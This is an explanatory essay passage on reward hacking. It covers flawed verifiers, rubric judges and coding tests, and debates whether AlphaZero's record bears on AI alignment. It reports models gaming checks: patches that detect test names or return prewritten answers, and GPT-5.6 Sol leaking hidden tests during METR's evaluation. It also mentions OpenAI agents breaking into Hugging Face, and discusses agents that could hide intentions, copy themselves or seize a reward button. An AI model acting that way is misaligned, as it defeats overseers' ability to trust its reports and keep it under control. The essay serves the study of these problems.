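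Before training, one of their models found a working input in 73.5 per cent of its attempts, so with b = 1, r has to exceed about 1.36 for honest reports to earn a higher average reward. When b was sufficiently larger than pr, the models learned to call buggy functions correct. When pr was three times b, two coding models made the opposite mistake and recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct functions.

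A formal proof is the strictest of the four checks. The model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. But the kernel verifies only the theorem as formally stated, which may not be the one intended. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers (it has none) but leaves "positive" out of the formal statement. A model can then give a valid proof that a solution exists by setting all three numbers to 0.

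Reliable proof checking also depends on the software around the kernel. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports that one benchmark accepted a Lean proof containing a custom command that switched off the kernel's check.

Rubrics extend the method to open questions, such as requests for medical advice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, becomes a reward. Criteria for things the answer should avoid have negative weights, and a language model judges whether each criterion holds. The reward is the sum of the absolute weights of the good criteria met and the bad ones avoided, divided by the sum of all the absolute weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 for naming the likely illness, 3 for advising an urgent appointment and −2 for recommending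 a dangerous dose. An answer that names the illness, omits the appointment and recommends no dangerous dose earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

Developers can also combine exact checks with a language model's judgement. The verifier for *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that use phone apps, requires exact matches for details such as identification numbers and uses a language model to judge free text such as the wording of an email. On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99 per cent of the runs the verifier accepted were real successes, compared with 53 per cent for a language model judging alone.

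### A study with an exact reward

Researchers usually have to rely on a second imperfect measure to tell how far a proxy has drifted from the true objective. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a task small enough for a program to calculate the true reward of every answer.

The task involves gates, sets of rules that allow or block an action by an AI agent. A gate's decision depends on ten features, such as the tool the agent tries to use and its level of authorisation. The values of these features can be combined in 124,416 ways, and a program can compute the decision for all of them. The language model has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible for it. A set of features is sufficient if their values settle the decision whatever values the other features have.

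The true reward, which the researchers call faithfulness, combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that matter to the decision. Recall, R, is the share of a minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites, taking whichever set it covers best. The reward is

2PR / (P + R)

with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features together determine a decision. An explanation that names just those three scores 1. An explanation that names eight features, including the three, has a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1, so it scores about 0.55.

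The sufficiency proxy checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. It gives both explanations the full score, so a model can score well by citing almost every feature.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the exact reward, and separately on imperfect versions of it. They tracked the true reward in every run. All runs began from the same model, which scored 0.731 on gates kept out of training. Where they trained twice, the table gives both results.

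| Reward used in training | True faithfulness at the end |
|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
| Exact reward with 5% noise | 0.821 |
| Exact reward with 15% noise | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact reward with 30% noise | 0.641 |
| Rules of the gate out of date | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar features lumped together | 0.844, 0.806 |
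| Language model as judge | 0.865 |

The exact reward produced an average of 0.871. In the first run on the sufficiency proxy, the proxy score reached 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667, so a developer who could see only the proxy would have thought the training had gone very well. The number of features in an explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second, but fell below four under the exact reward.

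Rewarding only the correct decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every answer already gave the right decision, so the answers in a group usually earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Three of the imperfect rewards (an out-of-date gate, lumped features and the language-model judge) did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score but usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group, so rewards that are all too high or too low by the same amount do not affect training.

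The researchers could predict much of this before training by testing how often each reward gave the worse of two explanations the higher score. The sufficiency proxy did so in 21 per cent of pairs, and the reward for the correct decision was no better than chance. Rewards that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that underrated them at the same rate of ranking errors. A repeat on other software gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5.

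The damage was smaller in further comparisons. In the original runs, models trained on the sufficiency proxy ended 0.218 below those trained on the exact reward. In ten further comparisons, which varied the model, the software and the numerical precision, the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096. It was positive in all ten but exceeded two standard errors in only seven. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller gap, but none accounted for it. They used one kind of task, one training recipe and no model larger than 4 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the padding, because the exact reward did not produce it, but developers cannot use it to predict how much damage to expect in a much larger model.

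Even the exact reward is exact only for one definition of a good explanation, and someone who wants short explanations would call it a proxy too. On real access policies, the model trained on the sufficiency proxy still cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest combined score of any model, 0.779 against 0.728 for the starting model. That difference was within the margin of error, and citing everything lowers the score only slightly on those policies.

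### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Most developers have no exact reward to compare with their verifier. Moya and colleagues asked what these developers could learn from the verifier's results alone. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q).

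Suppose training raises p from 60 to 80 per cent while q rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The reward has gone up by 20 points, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 54 to 48 per cent. In general, correctness falls while reward rises when

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p).

The left side is the loss from a larger share of accepted answers being wrong, and the right side is the gain from more answers passing the check. As wrong answers that pass make up more of the rewarded answers, they contribute more to the next update, which tends to produce even more of them.

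Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitoring program can detect these errors from the training record alone, however detailed it is. If the verifier accepts the same answers, it returns the same rewards whether all of them are correct or some are wrong. The model then receives the same updates and produces the same kinds of answers, so the record is identical in both cases and a monitor cannot tell them apart. A Go program's record does not have this problem, because a win under the rules is what its designers want.

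The proof assumes no outside knowledge of which answers are correct. In practice, an engineer who reads a program and sees that it recognises the test file will know that something is wrong. Moya and colleagues call such a judgement an audit, and designed a correction to training that uses audits of some answers. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall. The correction works only if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards errors.

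### Better judges for rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much a better verifier helps when training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In some runs the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92 per cent of criteria in both subjects.

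At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, most of the new credit the model was learning to get was for things that were not really in its answers. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, this model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

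The stronger judge gave about one-seventh as many false credits, but it made mostly the same types of mistake. Both judges credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as implied, and accepted related points in place of the required ones. The panel can also be wrong, and it agrees with human graders only about as well as they agree with each other.

When the researchers asked strong models to compare answers using the rubric, the strong models favoured the trained model, but without the rubric they favoured the model from before training. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. A better judge would not solve this problem, because even one that applied such a rubric perfectly would still reward that change.

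### Tests that accept wrong code

Arunkumar and colleagues, who study domains without an exact verifier, write that "in mathematics and code the verifier is exact". Recent audits of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that developers have widely used to compare coding models, contradict this claim for code. In each task, the model is given a description of a problem in an open-source Python project and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Hidden tests from the project determine whether the patch passes.

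*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a typical gap in test coverage. One task requires a change to escape(), a function that makes text safe to show on a web page. The function urlize(), which turns web addresses into links, needs a matching change, but the tests check only escape(), so a patch that omits the second change still passes.

Rajan measured how easily someone could exploit such gaps. A language model tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran the successful patches and the project's own fix on further inputs and compared their behaviour. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4 per cent), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the fix. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8 per cent of tasks, averaged over three runs. One patch checked the running code for the names of two test functions and changed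 its behaviour only when it found them.

Arunkumar and colleagues quote 28.5 per cent from an earlier version of this audit. Rajan has since lowered that figure because the supposed exploits on three tasks turned out to be correct fixes.

In these tests, the attacker saw the first 30 lines of the correct fix, which a model in training would not see. Without them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0 per cent of tasks. A patch may also differ from the project's fix and still be acceptable. Counting only differences on inputs that the problem description mentions lowers the rates to 8.2 per cent for the weaker attacker and 21.8 per cent for the stronger one. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

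Wrong patches also pass when nobody is trying to cheat the tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for the benchmark and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading coding agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (about 20 per cent) and lowered the top agent's score from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained logic errors and 35 were incomplete, so ordinary mistakes probably explain many of the rejections.

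Such errors get into training. Rajan examined 873 solutions that developers had used to train a coding model because they passed the tests. Of these, 19.4 per cent behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the task described, and a language model reviewing the evidence judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong. One of the solutions judged wrong checked for the random numbers in the test and returned the expected answers from a prewritten table. No person checked these verdicts, and two further reviews by language models gave rates between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent.

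A model may be able to cheat even when the tests have no gaps, if it can find the answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 corrections to 114 collections of training tasks during a single training run. One collection revealed the names of hidden tests, and another left the real fix in the project's stored history. Better tests would not have solved these problems, because the model had access to information it should not have had.

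### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4 per cent of the tasks were extremely hard or impossible, even for a perfect programmer, because of serious faults in the tests or the description.

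In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function named get_annotation, which the description did not mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that was not in the description. One description covered a single correction to a mathematical function, while the tests checked three. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

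OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for such failures, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, had serious faults.

A test like this, used as a training reward, would teach a model to guess or remember names. Suppose a model writes eight correct solutions and only one happens to use the name get_annotation. That solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and the other seven get −0.125. OpenAI found signs that models do remember such names. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter from Django's release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the task description did not clearly ask for it.

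OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, counting both kinds of error as well as unclear or misleading instructions. Human reviewers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. According to Rajan, engineers then spent 404 hours on a new version and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

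Attempts to reduce one kind of error can increase the other. Yu and colleagues checked their stricter tests by hand, found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the original fix, and corrected them before calculating their results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that this figure counts tasks with faulty tests, not the correct patches those tests would have rejected. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, and 61.9 per cent of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the project's own fix.

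A test gives an exact answer about the inputs it covers, but passing is still a proxy for correct code. Stockfish's developers can reduce their uncertainty by playing another 100,000 games, since each game has an exact result, but running the same unit tests another 100,000 times would not reveal that a test is missing.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Flawed checks also make it harder to measure what a finished model can do. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). Task length is measured by the time a person would need.

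In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed information about the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

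The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Estimates this high would be unreliable even without cheating, because only five of the 228 tasks in the test take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reports. METR concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

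Counting cheating as failure may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, because it might have been able to solve the same task without cheating. But counting cheating as success treats problems as solved when the model had only found a way to pass the check.

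## What people have inferred from the engines' record

Some researchers see AlphaZero's training as a method to extend beyond games, while others think it worked only because games are unusual. DeepMind wanted every win AlphaZero achieved, so it never had to decide how to count them, as METR did with the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

### Russell on fixed objectives

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people choose a fixed objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. He credits this model with most of the field's successes but considers it a mistake. He sees very little chance that people can specify what they want completely and correctly once a system leaves the laboratory or "artificially defined environments such as the simulated Go board".

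Russell accepts that a known objective may suit puzzles and games. But a system that recommends medical treatments has to serve patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and what they want in a given case is unknown to it at the start. He would therefore build machines that are uncertain about their objective and learn about it from what people do. In the simplest version, which he calls an assistance game, a person knows the reward, and a robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these as it observes the person's actions.

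One might think this changes nothing, since a machine could just maximise the average of the possible rewards. Russell replies that averaging works only if the machine cannot get any more evidence. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a patient wants to live as long as possible and a 40 per cent chance that the patient cares more about comfort. The values here are invented, and asking costs 1 point:

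| Action | Patient wants a long life | Patient wants comfort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Prescribe tablets | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Ask, then choose | 9 | 7 | 8.2 |

A machine that is unsure what people want should ask before it acts, unless it has no way to ask. A robot that is uncertain about its objective also has no reason to stop someone who knows better from switching it off. AlphaZero doesn't need to ask, because the rules define a win. Russell's theory keeps the standard model as a special case, for when people can specify their objectives fully "within the machine's scope of action". That condition depends on the limits of the task as well as on the reward.

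Russell's account predicts AlphaZero's success, so that success is not evidence against it. His warning about other systems rests mainly on argument, and he states it more strongly in some places than in others. He says that nobody can specify objectives that guarantee good outcomes, but also that the standard model makes a loss of control "almost inevitable". The second claim is much stronger, since a flawed reward does not always lead to harm. As an example, he says in a shorter paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that social media algorithms that maximise clicks learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably. His source is a magazine article he co-wrote.

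Russell also acknowledges that machines will find it hard to learn what people want. When someone loses a game of chess, they have made a move that led to a forced loss. A machine that assumed people always act on their preferences would conclude that the loser wanted to lose.

### Other ways in which games are unusual

Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reports similar doubts raised soon after AlphaZero's first results. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls games "a very, very unusual thing". A chess program needs only rewards of +1, 0 and −1, but the article notes that a self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and weigh the value of human life in uncertain situations.

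Chelsea Finn, who was then using AI to control robot arms, pointed out that the successes had all come in settings that a computer can simulate perfectly, whereas simulations of a robot arm miss details such as how surfaces touch. So if AlphaZero's method fails outside games, the cause may be a poor simulation rather than a poor reward.

In 2018, the article described StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map, as one that AI still could not beat. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists it among the games in which reinforcement learning has equalled or exceeded human performance. Hidden information and games of thousands of moves were therefore not lasting obstacles. But StarCraft II has a clear winner, so this progress is little evidence about tasks without one.

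### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

David Silver led much of DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero "did not leap the gap" between closed problems with precise rewards and open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. Developers turned instead to language models trained on human writing. These models can do many more tasks, but Silver and Sutton think the field gave up AlphaZero's ability to discover things no one knew.

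They want to combine the two and offer AlphaProof as a sign that this has begun. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs, generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, a formal proof can be checked exactly, much like the result of a finished game, so AlphaProof does not show how to handle ill-defined rewards.

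For other tasks, Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which measure an action's consequences in the world. Today, an expert often rates a model's answer without seeing what happens when someone follows it, so the model cannot learn a strategy that the expert underrates. A grounded reward could use exam results for a language tutor, carbon dioxide levels for a climate project or a user's report of whether a cake tasted good.

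Rewarding an AI for measured consequences avoids errors in an expert's predictions, but a measured consequence can still be a proxy. The CoastRunners score was a proxy even though it came from the game and not from anyone's opinion of the boat's steering.

Silver and Sutton recognise that no single measurement will give users what they want, so they suggest a reward that users can adjust. In its simplest form, this reward could be a weighted sum of measurements:

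r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a measurement and each w is its weight. The agent learns to raise r, while a second process uses feedback from the user to adjust the weights. (Silver and Sutton would allow a neural network in place of the sum.)

Suppose a fitness assistant earns 1 point for every 1,000 steps its user walks and 1 point for every hour of sleep. It earns 25 points if it gets the user to walk 20,000 steps and sleep five hours, but 18 for 10,000 steps and eight hours. If the user complains of exhaustion, the system can raise the reward for sleep to 4 points an hour. The gentler routine then earns 42 points and the harder one 40, so the assistant should switch to the gentler one. Silver and Sutton hope a small amount of such feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

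Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now pursuing reinforcement learning without human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning this kind of agent, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the proposed rewards would produce agents indifferent to people. An AI rewarded for the steps counted by a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

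Byrnes doesn't think adjustable weights solve this. If every available combination of weights leads to dangerous behaviour, a better way of choosing among them will not help. In the fitness example, shaking the tracker raises the reward whenever steps have a positive weight. Setting the weight to zero removes the incentive to shake the tracker, but also the reward for getting the user to walk.

A user might notice the shaken tracker and complain. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that a system which responds to human distress would change course as soon as it began to cause harm, though he does not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that feedback is another signal that a capable agent could manipulate or obtain by force.

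He accepts that developers can usually correct today's agents by training an agent, seeing what it does, changing the reward and trying again, which he calls the usual debugging loop. They could correct the CoastRunners boat, for example, by rewarding it for passing points along the course or by removing the targets. He expects the loop to fail once an agent can plan well enough to see that its programmers may interfere, because it could then hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere.

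Such an agent would also use learned estimates of value to choose its plans, and these may be wrong for unfamiliar plans. When KataGo misjudges a ring of stones in training, it loses one game, and the result can correct the estimate. Correction would come too late if the agent had already escaped its developers' control.

Silver and Sutton value AlphaZero partly because it found strategies that people had not thought of. Byrnes points out that another group at DeepMind, in its work on a training method called MONA, considers it dangerous when an AI uses strategies that people can't understand. People can tell whether a chess strategy won without understanding it, but when the reward is a proxy, they may need to understand a strategy to tell whether it succeeded or only scored well.

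Byrnes's examples are thought experiments about agents that do not yet exist. OpenAI's agents have since acted outside their task by breaking into Hugging Face, but they were built on language models. Byrnes considers language models a different case because much of their behaviour comes from human writing. He also thinks a safe reward function probably exists, although nobody has a plan for one that gives strong reason for confidence.

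### Could reward hacking hold back capabilities?

A commenter under Byrnes's post drew a more hopeful lesson from AlphaZero. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning produced vastly superhuman game-playing systems because developers could easily build environments that were almost impossible to hack and could generate unlimited data by self-play. If rewards elsewhere are easy to hack, more training may produce models that satisfy their graders without getting better at the work. Developers would then have to solve reward hacking before they could build extremely capable systems, and the solution might help with alignment too.

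The commenter imagined a company that assigns a million AI researchers to automate their own research. They write papers that look good but describe methods that don't work, and code that passes its tests but is useless. Progress stalls until someone finds a lasting solution to reward hacking.

Byrnes argued instead that AlphaZero succeeded because games can be learned without the better learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Such algorithms would cope with rare rewards in complicated environments, as people do over a lifetime of learning. With these algorithms, developers could avoid most reward hacking by having a person press a reward button only when sure they will not regret it.

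For example, someone could ask an AI to earn $1 billion, wait until the money is in the bank, check that nothing is wrong and then press the button. The person would not have to supervise or understand the work, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The AI does all the work in this example, which addresses the commenter's objection that human grading would remove most of the benefit of automation.

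The button would make running a business more like playing chess, because the reward would come only after the result is known. It would still be a proxy, since the owner might never learn about harm to other people. Byrnes says the button would work only until the AI could seize it. He also thinks it would fail for alignment research, because experts have disagreed about alignment for years and a wrong argument might convince whoever holds the button. The commenter was more optimistic that people can check a solution they could not have found themselves.

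Later events count somewhat against both Byrnes and the commenter. Byrnes expected developers to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon and without new ideas, but METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show that newer models still cheat. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is much more capable than o3, so reward hacking has not yet stopped progress in the way the commenter suggested.

### Does a chess program want to win?

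Byrnes worries about agents that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Whether AlphaZero's record is relevant to this worry depends partly on whether a chess program has goals.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, an online post, argues that a trained chess program does not have the goal of winning. Once trained, the program receives no reward for winning. It does not object if its opponent makes an illegal move, set traps for weak players or look for more games. "Trying to win" describes its choices among legal moves well, but many different goals would lead to the same choices. Only a few of those goals would also make it try to win by other means, and nothing in its training would have led it to acquire one of them.

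According to *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a Utrecht University blog post, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in his paper on "basic AI drives" that a computer with the goal of winning at chess would threaten anything that stood in its way, including people. The post rejects this view.

In reply to the post on chess programs, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a chess program does pursue a goal and is safe because it has so few possible outputs. Someone could list them all in advance and check that none is dangerous, which is impossible for a general system. The check would also have to cover the surrounding software, since the tic-tac-toe program crashed its opponents just by sending coordinates.

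MIRI uses chess to make two limited points: programs can outperform people at a task that requires thought, and they can pursue one goal over many moves. The staff member had never heard anyone claim that enough optimisation would make a chess program dangerous.

The post's author was not persuaded that the number of outputs matters most. A language model has an enormous number of possible outputs, but the author would not expect one trained to play chess to want to win in any wider sense, because training would not reward that. The author counts a system as having a goal only if a simple description of the goal predicts what the system does, and "trying to win" predicts a chess program's behaviour only on the board.

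Much of this disagreement is about what "goal" means. Under either explanation, AlphaZero's good behaviour is weak evidence about general agents. It may have no goal beyond the board and so no reason to interfere with anything else, or it may have such a goal but no way to act on it, because it can only choose moves.

### A powerful plan from a simple search

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an online post based on a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues more generally that searching for a plan that works is dangerous. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, the post argues, most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources in ways that people would not accept, because a plan that works can be described much more briefly than everything people value. By this argument, even a program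 that only suggests plans would be dangerous.

A commenter, evidently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, replaced "cure cancer" in the argument with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". He said the argument then clearly fails, despite having the same structure, because chess programs find winning plans without seeking resources. Ngo accepted that the argument might hold for a plan to take over the galaxy, but asked why curing cancer should be closer to that than to chess, given that curing cancer and beating a grandmaster both look hard to people.

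Chess shows that a search for very powerful plans can sometimes be simple to specify. A programmer needs to define the legal moves, what each move does to the board and who has won. Someone in the discussion wondered whether alignment might be similar.

One reply was that the search is safe because people can fully describe the search space. A person who had to beat a grandmaster by any means would get a copy of Stockfish rather than study chess, and a general AI with the same task might look for similar shortcuts, such as acquiring more computers. Another reply was that an extremely powerful optimiser might drug the grandmaster. Ngo agreed that an arbitrarily powerful system would be dangerous, but he was asking what the first system able to do a useful task would be like.

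Another participant proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is hard but isolated, while starting a billion-dollar company is hard and involves many people. Ngo replied that this leaves open how hard or how connected to the world a task must be before it becomes dangerous.

His chess example refutes the claim that any task too hard for people requires a dangerous planner, but it does not show where curing cancer falls on the scale. Curing cancer lacks the features that make the search simple in chess, because nobody can list every action that might help, simulate its effects exactly or write a complete test for an acceptable cure.

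### How much should a clean record change anyone's mind?

A short calculation comparing two hypotheses can show how much evidence the engines provide. The first is that hard optimisation is benign, so a system will not exploit gaps in its reward even when it can. The second is that a system under hard optimisation will exploit every gap it can reach. A record counts as clean if it contains no reward hacking, so KataGo's defeats do not count against it.

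AlphaZero had almost no gaps to exploit, so a clean record is very likely either way. Say its probability is 99 per cent if optimisation is benign and 97 per cent if it exploits every gap. By Bayes' rule, someone who started with even odds should then give the benign hypothesis a probability of

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97) = 0.505

The record has moved them from 50 per cent to 50.5.

Records from more engines add little evidence. Ten independent records of the same strength would raise the probability to only 55 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take 145. AlphaZero, Leela Zero and KataGo are also far from independent. They use similar methods and rewards, so whatever kept one record clean probably kept the others clean too.

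How informative a clean record is depends on the chance g that the program had a gap it could exploit, and the chance f that it would find and use such a gap if the exploitation hypothesis were true. If the two hypotheses otherwise make a clean record equally likely, someone who starts with even odds should, after seeing a clean record, give the benign hypothesis a probability of 1 / (2 − gf), which increases with gf.

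| Chance of a gap (g) | Chance of finding and using it (f) | Probability that optimisation is benign |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 50.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 50.3% |
| 50% | 90% | 64.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 90.9% |

The first row is close to AlphaZero's situation. The second row could describe an engine that can type commands but has to discover a harmful one by chance. A clean record is strong evidence only in the last row, where the program almost certainly had a gap and would probably have found it.

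The record must also include any failures. Developers who follow Byrnes's debugging loop correct the exploits they notice and may release only the corrected system. That system's record would then appear free of failures even if optimisation exploits every gap.

The engines' record is evidence against some other views. Suppose someone believes that hard optimisation tends to corrupt a system whatever its reward, and that AlphaZero therefore had only a 50 per cent chance of a clean record. If they started with even odds between this view and the benign hypothesis, AlphaZero's clean record alone should lower their confidence in this view from 50 to 34 per cent. The engines' record is also strong evidence against the views that a program needs human examples to surpass people, or that it cannot pursue one goal through a long series of moves.

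Developers could test the exploitation hypothesis more directly by deliberately giving an engine a gap. AlphaGo Zero chooses from 362 moves, and its designers could add a 363rd that immediately ends the game and records a win for whoever plays it. A program choosing at random from all 363 would play the extra move within 200 moves in about 42 per cent of games, so the engine would soon find it in training. The engine would then almost certainly learn to end every game on the first turn, because its search would find a certain win from every position and its training would keep making the extra move more likely. If it learned to play Go instead, that would be strong evidence for the benign hypothesis.
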